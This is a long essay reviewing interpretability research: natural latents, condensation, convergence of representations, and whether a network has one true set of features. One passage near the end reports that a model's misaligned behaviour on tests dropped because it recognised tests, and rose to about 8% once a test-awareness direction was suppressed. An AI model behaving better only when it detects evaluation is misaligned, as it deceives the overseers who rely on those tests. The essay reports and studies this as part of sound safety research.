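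Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two runs are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. But each run only gives an estimate of the bias, with a standard error of about 0.016 for a nearly fair coin, so the exact bias fails redundancy.

It is easier to recover whether most of the flips in the first run were heads. Given the second run, the average uncertainty about this is only 0.058 bits, almost all of it from nearly fair coins. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The true uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

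The majority is not a natural latent either, because it contains at most one bit, while the two runs share about 3.9 bits. In a similar example with a die, *Approximately deterministic natural latents* suggests specifying the bias only "to reasonable precision". For the coin, the precision makes a large difference. The table shows approximate values, in bits, when we record only which interval contains the bias. The last column gives the uncertainty that the theorem allows between two variables with these errors.

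| Width of interval | Information in the interval | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Allowed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

Wide intervals discard information that the runs share, and narrow ones include detail that neither run can recover. Even with a width of 0.1, the theorem allows two observers to disagree about almost half of the information. More flips reduce the errors only relative to the total amount of information. With 100 times as many flips, intervals of 0.01 would have about the same errors as intervals of 0.1 have now, but contain twice as much information.

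### When no natural latent exists

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. An exact natural latent would have to satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for every combination of values that can occur. All four can, so f₁(0), f₁(1), f₂(0) and f₂(1) must all be equal, and the latent is a constant. But conditioning on a constant leaves the two bits correlated, so no exact natural latent exists.

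Observers can then explain the data in incompatible ways. Alice might treat X₁ as the cause and X₂ as a noisy copy of it, while Bob might do the reverse. A third observer might treat both as copies of a hidden bit, each with an error rate of about 5.3%. All three make identical predictions, and none of their variables determines another.

The approximate theorem does not help here. A constant has a mediation error of 0.53 bits, and X₁ has no mediation error but has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits. If we count the redundancy errors for the two parts separately, the theorem limits the uncertainty about X₁ given the constant to 0.53 + 0.47 = 1 bit, which is all the information X₁ contains.

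The same argument rules out an exact natural latent whenever two parts of the data are dependent but every combination of their values is possible. Even a little noise makes every combination possible. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting cases are usually approximate, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how small the errors are for the data being studied.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all parts of the data. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows many variables, each relevant to some of the parts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the only goal is to minimize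 the total text fetched. Putting facts that several answers share into one notebook saves the clerk from fetching them twice. In the theory itself, the answers are called given variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy measures the length of the text.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three tokens. A fair coin picks animals or tools as the topic. Each token is then cat or dog if the topic is animals, and hammer or saw if it is tools. With a separate notebook for each token, answering a question about tokens 1 and 2 requires reading 4 bits, although the two tokens contain only 3 bits of information because they share a topic. A better system has one notebook for the topic, tagged with all three tokens, and one for each token that records which of the topic's two words that token is. Answering any question then requires reading exactly as many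 bits as the answer contains, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation.

The tags matter as much as the contents. If the topic notebook were tagged only for tokens 2 and 3, the notebook for token 1 would have to repeat the topic, and the question about tokens 1 and 2 would again take 4 bits.

Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same given variables must agree cumulatively. As Kirchner explains, for any set of tags, the notebooks with that set or a broader one together contain the same information in both systems. Individual notebooks can still differ. The notebook for token 1 could separate cat and hammer from dog and saw, or it could separate cat and saw from dog and hammer. Either bit identifies the word once the topic is known, so both systems are perfect. The theorem therefore makes the topic canonical but not the bit that distinguishes the words within it. Condensation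 also keeps all information with the same tags in a single variable, so it cannot separate two features relevant to exactly the same data.

Some data have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation, as Demski points out. Take two independent fair bits and a third that is 1 when they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a perfect system could not contain a notebook used for more than one of them. It would need three notebooks of one bit each. Answering a question about all three would then require reading 3 bits, although the answer contains only 2, because any two of the bits determine the third.

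*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes three weaker conditions that still lead to agreement. First, there must not be too many latent variables. Second, any large enough group of the given variables to which a latent variable contributes must nearly determine that latent variable. Third, two collections of latent variables must be nearly independent given the variables they share, provided that each collection contains every latent variable with broader tags than any one of its members.

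If two condensations meet these conditions, and the sets of tags within each are different enough, their latent variables should match one-to-one. Each variable is then nearly determined by its partner together with the broader variables. In one example, several dice have unknown biases, and each given variable is the sum from rolling two of the dice once. If every die appears in enough sums and the mix of pairs is suitable, the biases are the shared concepts.

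Without well-separated tags, the guarantee is weaker. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, a path built from many small random steps. One observer can summarise it by its position at some middle point, then at points within each half, and so on. Another may choose different points and also get a good description. The two sets of variables do not match one-to-one, but a few of one observer's variables nearly determine each of the other's.

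Kirchner tried condensation on language models, using its cost to compare sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis. Each feature served as a notebook, tagged with the token positions it correlated with. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving. It also did better than principal components on the opening words of children's stories. Principal components did better on a task where GPT-2 small had to detect that the last of six words repeated the first. The identity of the repeated word is a single concept with 50 possible values, but the autoencoder split it into separate features for individual words. These results suggest that the cost can reveal needless splitting. They do not test the agreement theorem, because Kirchner did not check whether two low-cost sets of features contain the same concepts.

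### Do trained networks converge?

The theorems establish what observers must share if certain conditions hold. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth further claims that most human concepts are of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on roughly the same ones. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea for neural networks in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

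Their evidence came mainly from neighbour overlap. For each input, this measure lists the inputs with the closest activations in each of two networks and counts how many appear on both lists. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once.

Similarity scores between networks can be high by chance. Suppose two networks produce unrelated random activations on 1,000 inputs. The basic linear form of CKA is about 0.09 if each network has 100 dimensions, but about 0.5 if each has 1,000. Wider networks can therefore seem more alike merely because of their width. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score because they have more pairs of layers.

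In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected similarity scores for chance by comparing each one with scores for randomly re-paired inputs. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend for larger models to be more alike then mostly disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but remained for neighbour overlap. As models grew, their representations became more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were.

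The correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over all layers can itself eliminate the global trend, so whether networks converge globally remains open. They also found that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement recur reliably between independently trained models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the networks converge to. There is good evidence that networks agree about neighbours, and the dispute is mostly about stronger forms of agreement.

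Even perfect agreement on neighbour overlap and CKA would not select a single decomposition. Rotating one network's activations changes neither measure. If two networks' activations differed only by a rotation, any equivariant method would find matching features in both, but different equivariant methods could find different features.

A simpler explanation for the convergence is that the networks have similar data and architectures. Most large models learn from text and images that people produced, and many are transformers trained in similar ways. Shared data alone can explain some common structure. Karkada and colleagues, for example, derived the circle of months from how often words occur together in text. Networks trained on images and on text differ more, but photographs and captions both reflect what people chose to record. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more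 modest hypothesis, that models converge on the statistical structure behind their observations. It also warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations.

The theorem about natural latents assumes that the observers agree about the data, so shared data is not an objection to it. Shared data does limit what we can infer from the convergence of today's networks about observers with different senses or instruments. Shared architecture is a more serious problem, because it might lead two networks to agree on concepts that other good models of the same data would not need.

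Broader comparisons could help separate these explanations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors thought to make models converge, such as scale, also make them more like human brains. Although brains do not share the transformer architecture, they do share human language, so a positive result would not rule out the effect of shared data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that predict the results of actions. The clearest test would vary the architecture and the data separately. Peng and colleagues varied the texts but not the embedding model, and found that only some dictionary entries recurred.

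### Shared concepts in a single network

Suppose a language model reads the first half of a document, and its activations allow it to predict the second half as well as anyone could from that text. The activations then satisfy mediation between the two halves, so they determine any natural latent of the document. But the theorem allows the function that recovers the latent from the activations to be arbitrarily complicated. The unprocessed text of the first half also satisfies mediation and determines the same latent. The theorem therefore does not imply that the network has a direction for the latent or that its later layers use one.

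Two networks that predict flips of the same coin can share the concept of its bias, the probability of heads, while storing different quantities. If the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best estimate of it after a heads and b tails is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2), which is also the best probability to give heads on the next flip. After three heads and one tail, this is 2/3. One network might store the numbers of heads and tails, and another the number of heads and the total number of flips. Both can compute this estimate exactly from what they store, so both predict as well as possible. Neither needs a separate unit for the bias, and the estimate may appear only in the output.

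The tokens that condensation assigns to a concept can also differ from those a network uses the concept to predict. In Kirchner's example with three tokens, the topic concerns all three, so the best system tags it with all three. A language model learns the topic only by reading token 1, so it can use the topic only to predict tokens 2 and 3. Tags based on the topic's effect on predictions would therefore leave out token 1, and condensation penalises that arrangement. Kirchner concludes that condensation in its present form describes the structure of the data, and that researchers interested in the model's behaviour should ask which predictions a concept affects.

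Demski suggests applying condensation to a network's activations instead of its data. This requires choosing which variables to treat as given. If they are the coordinates of the residual stream, rotating the stream can change the result without changing the network's function. Demski (2026) also notes in *Condensation and relevance* that networks often spread meaning across a whole vector. If every feature affects every coordinate, all the features have the same tags, and condensation combines them into one variable.

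The theory also puts no limit on computation, since the clerks can follow any instructions, however many steps they take. Demski considers this a weakness in a model of cognition. A network has a limited number of layers and neurons, so it may store an intermediate result because recomputing it would take too many steps, even though no ideal observer would need it. Such a result could be essential to how the network works without being a concept that other observers share.

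## What it means to recover a model's true ontology

An intermediate result that only one network needs would still belong to that network's ontology, the set of things and properties in terms of which it represents the world. A researcher who claims to have recovered this ontology relies on three premises:

- Features: the model's ontology is a set of features.
- Uniqueness: exactly one set of features meets the right criteria.
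- Recovery: the researcher's method finds that set.

Few researchers defend the whole argument, but many describe their work as if they accepted it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, units that do not divide into simpler factors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams and colleagues) quotes Bereska and Gavves on the search for "the true, disentangled features" and calls the assumption behind this search the One True Decomposition.

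### Whether an ontology is a list of features

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts two assumptions behind the Features premise. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents all or nearly all the features it uses as directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation.

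A direction could matter to a computation without representing any property of the input. Smith's example is a counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter has a definite role, but researchers who look only at the inputs that activate it might find that those inputs have nothing in common.

Smith's other objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, without any part that encodes it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave that move a higher expected value. Smith points out that the program may not represent the reasons for this choice anywhere. In that case, a complete list of AlphaZero's features would leave out some of what it knows about chess.

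Tacit knowledge does not require a search, so a neural network could have it even though AlphaZero's search runs outside its network and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. For example, many separate circuits and heuristics could together make a network follow the rule for moving knights, without any feature for the rule. Similarly, saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" does not explain how it computes that feature, which might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar. An account of the ontology may therefore have to start from circuits and treat features as by-products of them.

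Even if a network uses only directions, they need not form a dictionary. Suppose a layer stores a rectangle's height and width as two coordinates. One later component reads the height along the direction (1, 0), another reads the width along (0, 1), and a third reads their sum along (1, 1) to work out the perimeter. For a height of 3 and a width of 2, the three values are 3, 2 and 5. Adding up the directions with these values as coefficients gives (8, 7), but the activation is (3, 2). All three quantities could reasonably be counted as part of the ontology, yet a dictionary made of these three directions cannot use their values as its coefficients.

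In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as the unit of analysis as a hypothesis. They cite the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode a task's variables after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to one of them. A researcher who had studied only selective neurons would have missed this. On their approach, the Features premise may be true of some behaviours and false of others, and experiments at neighbouring levels can help show which.

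### Similarity and the choice of properties

The Uniqueness premise needs criteria that favour some properties over others. Smith asks whether dog is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether dog is simpler than greyhound. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969) that logic alone can't answer such questions. His ugly duckling theorem states that if all possible properties count equally, any two different objects share the same number of properties, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

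The proof treats each property as the set of objects that have it. For n objects there are 2ⁿ such sets. Any two objects both belong to 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out. With a blue square, a blue circle, a red square and a red circle, there are 16 properties, and every pair of objects shares four. The blue square and the blue circle share the property of being blue, while the blue square and the red circle share the property of being either a blue square or a red circle.

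Similarity therefore depends on which properties we count, or how much weight we give them. The table shows how many properties the blue square shares with each other shape under three rules.

| Properties that count | Blue circle | Red square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The 14 that a linear test can detect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only blue, red, square and circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

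The second rule assumes that a network stores colour on one axis and shape on another, each as 1 or −1. A straight line can then separate any group of the four coloured shapes from the rest, except for the two pairs at opposite corners. Requiring linearity therefore excludes only two properties, and "anything but a red circle" still counts as much as "blue".

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction. Something is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Before that date, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second hypothesis implies that emeralds not examined before the date are blue. We can't reject grue just because its definition mentions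 a date, since someone who started with grue and its counterpart bleen, which swaps green and blue, would have to mention the date to define green.

The names researchers give to latents face the same problem. In one real case, Dorrell found a latent that was active on French loan words. "French loan word" and "French word" both fit its activity on English text, but only "French word" predicts how often it is active on French text. Unlike with Goodman's emeralds, researchers can test a network further at any time by running it on unusual text and inspecting its weights. These tests rule out many bad names, but researchers still have to choose the vocabulary in which to state the results.

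David Lewis gave a realist answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), arguing that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The most natural properties, such as those of fundamental physics, account for real similarities between things. The longer another property's definition in terms of these would be, the less natural it is. Green is then more natural than grue, and an interpreter should prefer green when both fit. This view would help the Uniqueness premise if anyone could apply it to features, but nobody can say how long a definition of "Korean text" in terms of physics would be. A network may also rely on a very unnatural property that happened to work on its training data.

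Deriving the weights from the network seems more promising, since its later layers respond to some properties and ignore others. If its activations are exact sparse sums of sufficiently varied features, one dictionary is provably the most economical. But *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford University website, describes the conditions for such uniqueness as unlikely in practice. The researcher must also justify using sparsity as the criterion.

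### Rivals that translate and rivals that conflict

Two descriptions can differ without contradicting each other. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, but we can convert one into the other without changing any prediction. The same is true of a network's features before and after a rotation of the residual stream. If we could translate between all rival decompositions of a network in this way, the Uniqueness premise would be true in every sense that matters, because we could identify the ontology with what the translations preserve.

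Other rival accounts conflict, such as those of the XOR network based on neurons P and Q. They predict different results for the same intervention, so at most one is right.

A fine description can usually be translated into a coarse one, but not the reverse. If we know an animal is a beagle, we can infer that it is a dog, but knowing that it is a dog isn't enough to infer its breed. The two descriptions are compatible, and a network could use both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* introduces interpretive compression, a measure of how abstract an interpretation is, which helps to separate differences in level of detail from real disagreements.

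Two descriptions can translate perfectly into each other but differ on what counts as changing one thing. Postponing a green emerald's examination until after Goodman's date turns it from grue to bleen, though it stays green. Nothing has happened to the stone, so a realist has a causal reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Researchers can look for similar reasons to prefer one description of a network, but only after deciding which of its parts can change separately.

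In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the matter, because the linguist also has to translate "the same". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

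For a network, this means a feature could have a unique direction without a unique meaning. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from the philosopher Harding for when an activation pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that inserting the pattern when the property is absent leads the model to act as if the property were present.

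These conditions exclude patterns that merely correlate with a property, but they can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because every test that involves one involves the other. This is rarely a practical problem, since the two meanings lead to the same predictions. A researcher can distinguish more ordinary rival meanings, such as "cat" and "cat-shaped thing", by showing the network a cat-shaped cushion.

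### Evidence that a method has found the features

The Recovery premise is the easiest to test, and current methods often fail even on artificial activations with known features. Better methods might succeed, but on a real network researchers need a way to check the result without already knowing the true features.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a forum post, proposes testing whether five features from a sparse autoencoder can be told apart from five invented ones with similar properties by examining the network's weights. In the toy models of superposition, the weights are visibly adjusted to the feature directions. If a language model's weights show no difference between the autoencoder's features and the invented ones, the autoencoder may have found structure in the text that the model does not use. The test is a good way to check whether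 features are relevant to the model, but several different sets of directions could pass it.

Interventions provide stronger evidence, though they are easy to misread. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finch experiments in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song immediately, while permanent damage caused only a temporary loss. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions downstream. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, so the change in the output doesn't isolate that head's contribution. To establish a feature's role, researchers have to predict which later quantities will change, which will not, and when.

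The top level of Shi and colleagues' scale of claims requires that an account in terms of features correctly predict the results of interventions that researchers did not use to construct it. A list of features that passes this test is very likely to describe something real about the network. Identifying the individual directions is a separate level, and Shi and colleagues stress that the levels do not simply imply one another.

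### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

Realists expect a trained network to have natural divisions that don't depend on how we describe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view in detail, arguing that a network that generalises contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument for scientific realism. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about new data, so their internal structure probably corresponds to structure in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of a network. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions, it probably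 matches the ur-explanation.

This is a good argument that there is something to find, but a weaker argument that it is unique. Different dictionaries can predict the same activations equally well, so predictive success doesn't favor any one of them. A complete record of the network's arithmetic also predicts every activation without mentioning any features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject such records because they are neither concise nor illuminating, but how concise an explanation is depends on the language it is written in. Hu and colleagues add that a model may use computations quite different from those that produced its data, so researchers can't assume that its mechanisms match the world's.

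Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that which explanation is best for a person depends on that person's concepts and aims. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. These claims are consistent with a unique ur-explanation, but they leave unclear at what precision it is unique.

Pragmatists choose a decomposition to suit the task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind in 2025, recommends judging methods by their results on objective tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders at a given sparsity, but found it hard to say what a lower but nonzero error meant. It learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. They helped researchers discover things they had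 not thought to look for, but classifiers built on their latents mostly did not generalise better to new kinds of data. The team doubts that searching for a network's true decomposition is the best use of most researchers' time, though it does not deny that one exists.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends trying to understand networks fully, because a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning and because future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. Gao reports circuits with only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while an earlier circuit for a behaviour of similar complexity had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each.

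However, these simpler circuits come from new networks that Gao's team trained to have few connections. They are evidence that engineers can build networks that divide more clearly into parts, and Gao thinks the techniques could be extended to existing models. One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because certainty about any answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Neither position requires a unique decomposition, since someone could understand a network fully through any of several equivalent descriptions.

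Pluralists think no single level of description is the real one. Williams and colleagues compare networks with organisms, which biologists study as organs, cells and molecules. A neuron's firing is a simple event at one level, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains it at the level below. Both levels are real, and a researcher's goals determine which matters more. On this view, it is unsurprising that a larger dictionary splits a latent into narrower ones, and the splitting may not be a problem.

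The comparison with organs and cells works better for dogs and breeds than for other results. Organs consist of cells, so the two descriptions fit together. Two dictionaries from different random seeds need not fit together this way, and a latent for words starting with S that misses "short" is a poor description at any level. Méloux and colleagues still found many rival explanations when they kept the level of detail and the purpose fixed. Pluralism therefore explains some of the variety but does not show that every decomposition is equally good. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which in practice brings them close to the pragmatists.

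Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) suggests a position between realism and pragmatism. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. Suppose a row of 1,000 black and white dots follows a 20-bit rule with 10% exceptions, which take about 469 bits to specify. A 350-bit rule for the same row has 2% exceptions, which take about 141 bits. Both descriptions need about 490 bits, roughly half the length of the full list. Both patterns are therefore real, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Dennett accepted that two accounts of a person's beliefs might differ in the same way, with no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

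*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It argues that grammatical structure can be a real pattern even if it does not correspond to any single circuit. Similarly, people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although most have never thought about it and probably nothing in their heads corresponds to that belief alone. The paper also expresses doubt that interpretability will give a clean answer about which algorithms are the real ones. Dennett's standard still excludes a lookup table, because it is no shorter than the data. Under this standard, a model can have a real ontology that researchers can discover, but it may have more than one.

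### Which uses need a unique decomposition

Predicting or steering a model's behaviour requires causal accuracy. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not give a better one. The researchers did not need a list of the model's other features or proof that this one was atomic.

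Many directions could have had the same effect. If a later layer reads the activation along r, subtracting a vector v lowers the reading by v · r. Changing v by any vector perpendicular to r has no effect on this reading but may affect other parts of the network. If the subtraction had also directly weakened the model's reluctance to misbehave, the figure of 8% would have been too high. Google DeepMind's team considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It requires knowing how the intervention works, which a unique dictionary would not reveal by itself.

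Establishing that a model lacks a concept requires a complete list of its features. Some researchers have proposed making AI systems safe by listing all their features and checking each one. Smith points out that finding a dangerous feature is much easier than guaranteeing that there is none. For example, autoencoders trained on web text mostly lacked good latents for refusal, so an auditor who used only those autoencoders might have wrongly concluded that the model had no concept of refusal.

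Testing on more data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a concept is active on one input in a million, a random sample of three million inputs still has a 5% chance of missing it. A concept that depends on a secret phrase might never appear in a random sample of any practical size.

Even a dictionary that reconstructs activations perfectly can lack an entry for a concept the model uses. The dictionary with nine entries for coloured shapes can rebuild every activation without an entry for blue, even if a later layer responds to blue. Researchers therefore need a rule for which combinations of entries count as concepts. If every combination counts, then by Watanabe's reasoning any property that distinguishes some inputs from others is present, as long as the activations preserve the differences between them. Researchers can test a narrower claim, such as that no linear classifier can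 detect the property at any layer. This requires a complete search within the stated class of classifiers, but it does not require a unique dictionary. Even if the claim is true, the model may still have the knowledge in a tacit or nonlinear form.

Translating a model's knowledge into human terms requires concepts that apply consistently. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and selected positions that illustrated them. After studying these positions, four top grandmasters became better at solving others that involved the same concepts. This kind of teaching works only if a concept refers to the same kind of position in the examples and in the test, but it does not require other researchers to divide the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge in the same way.

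Translating a network's concept does not require people to have that concept already. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the hypothesis that networks and people learn the same concepts from the weaker hypothesis that people can come to understand a network's concepts with the right explanation. The weaker hypothesis is enough for translation, and the grandmasters' progress is some evidence for it.

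A complete lexicon would be harder to produce. If a laboratory named every latent of a large autoencoder, many of them would have no counterpart in an autoencoder trained with a different random seed. The laboratory could keep the names stable by always using the first autoencoder, but the divisions between concepts would then partly reflect that autoencoder's seed. The laboratory could not claim that a translation into those concepts was in the model's own terms.

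Researchers who use a model to learn about the world have another way to check a translation. Hu and colleagues recommend treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the subject the model was trained on, and testing it with new data or experiments. If a feature of a protein model suggests an unknown kind of structure, biologists can look for that structure in real proteins. The result does not depend on whether the feature came from the only correct dictionary.

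Counting concepts does require a canonical decomposition, as the two dictionaries for coloured shapes illustrate. Otherwise, a claim that one model has more concepts than another may only reflect the choice of dictionary.
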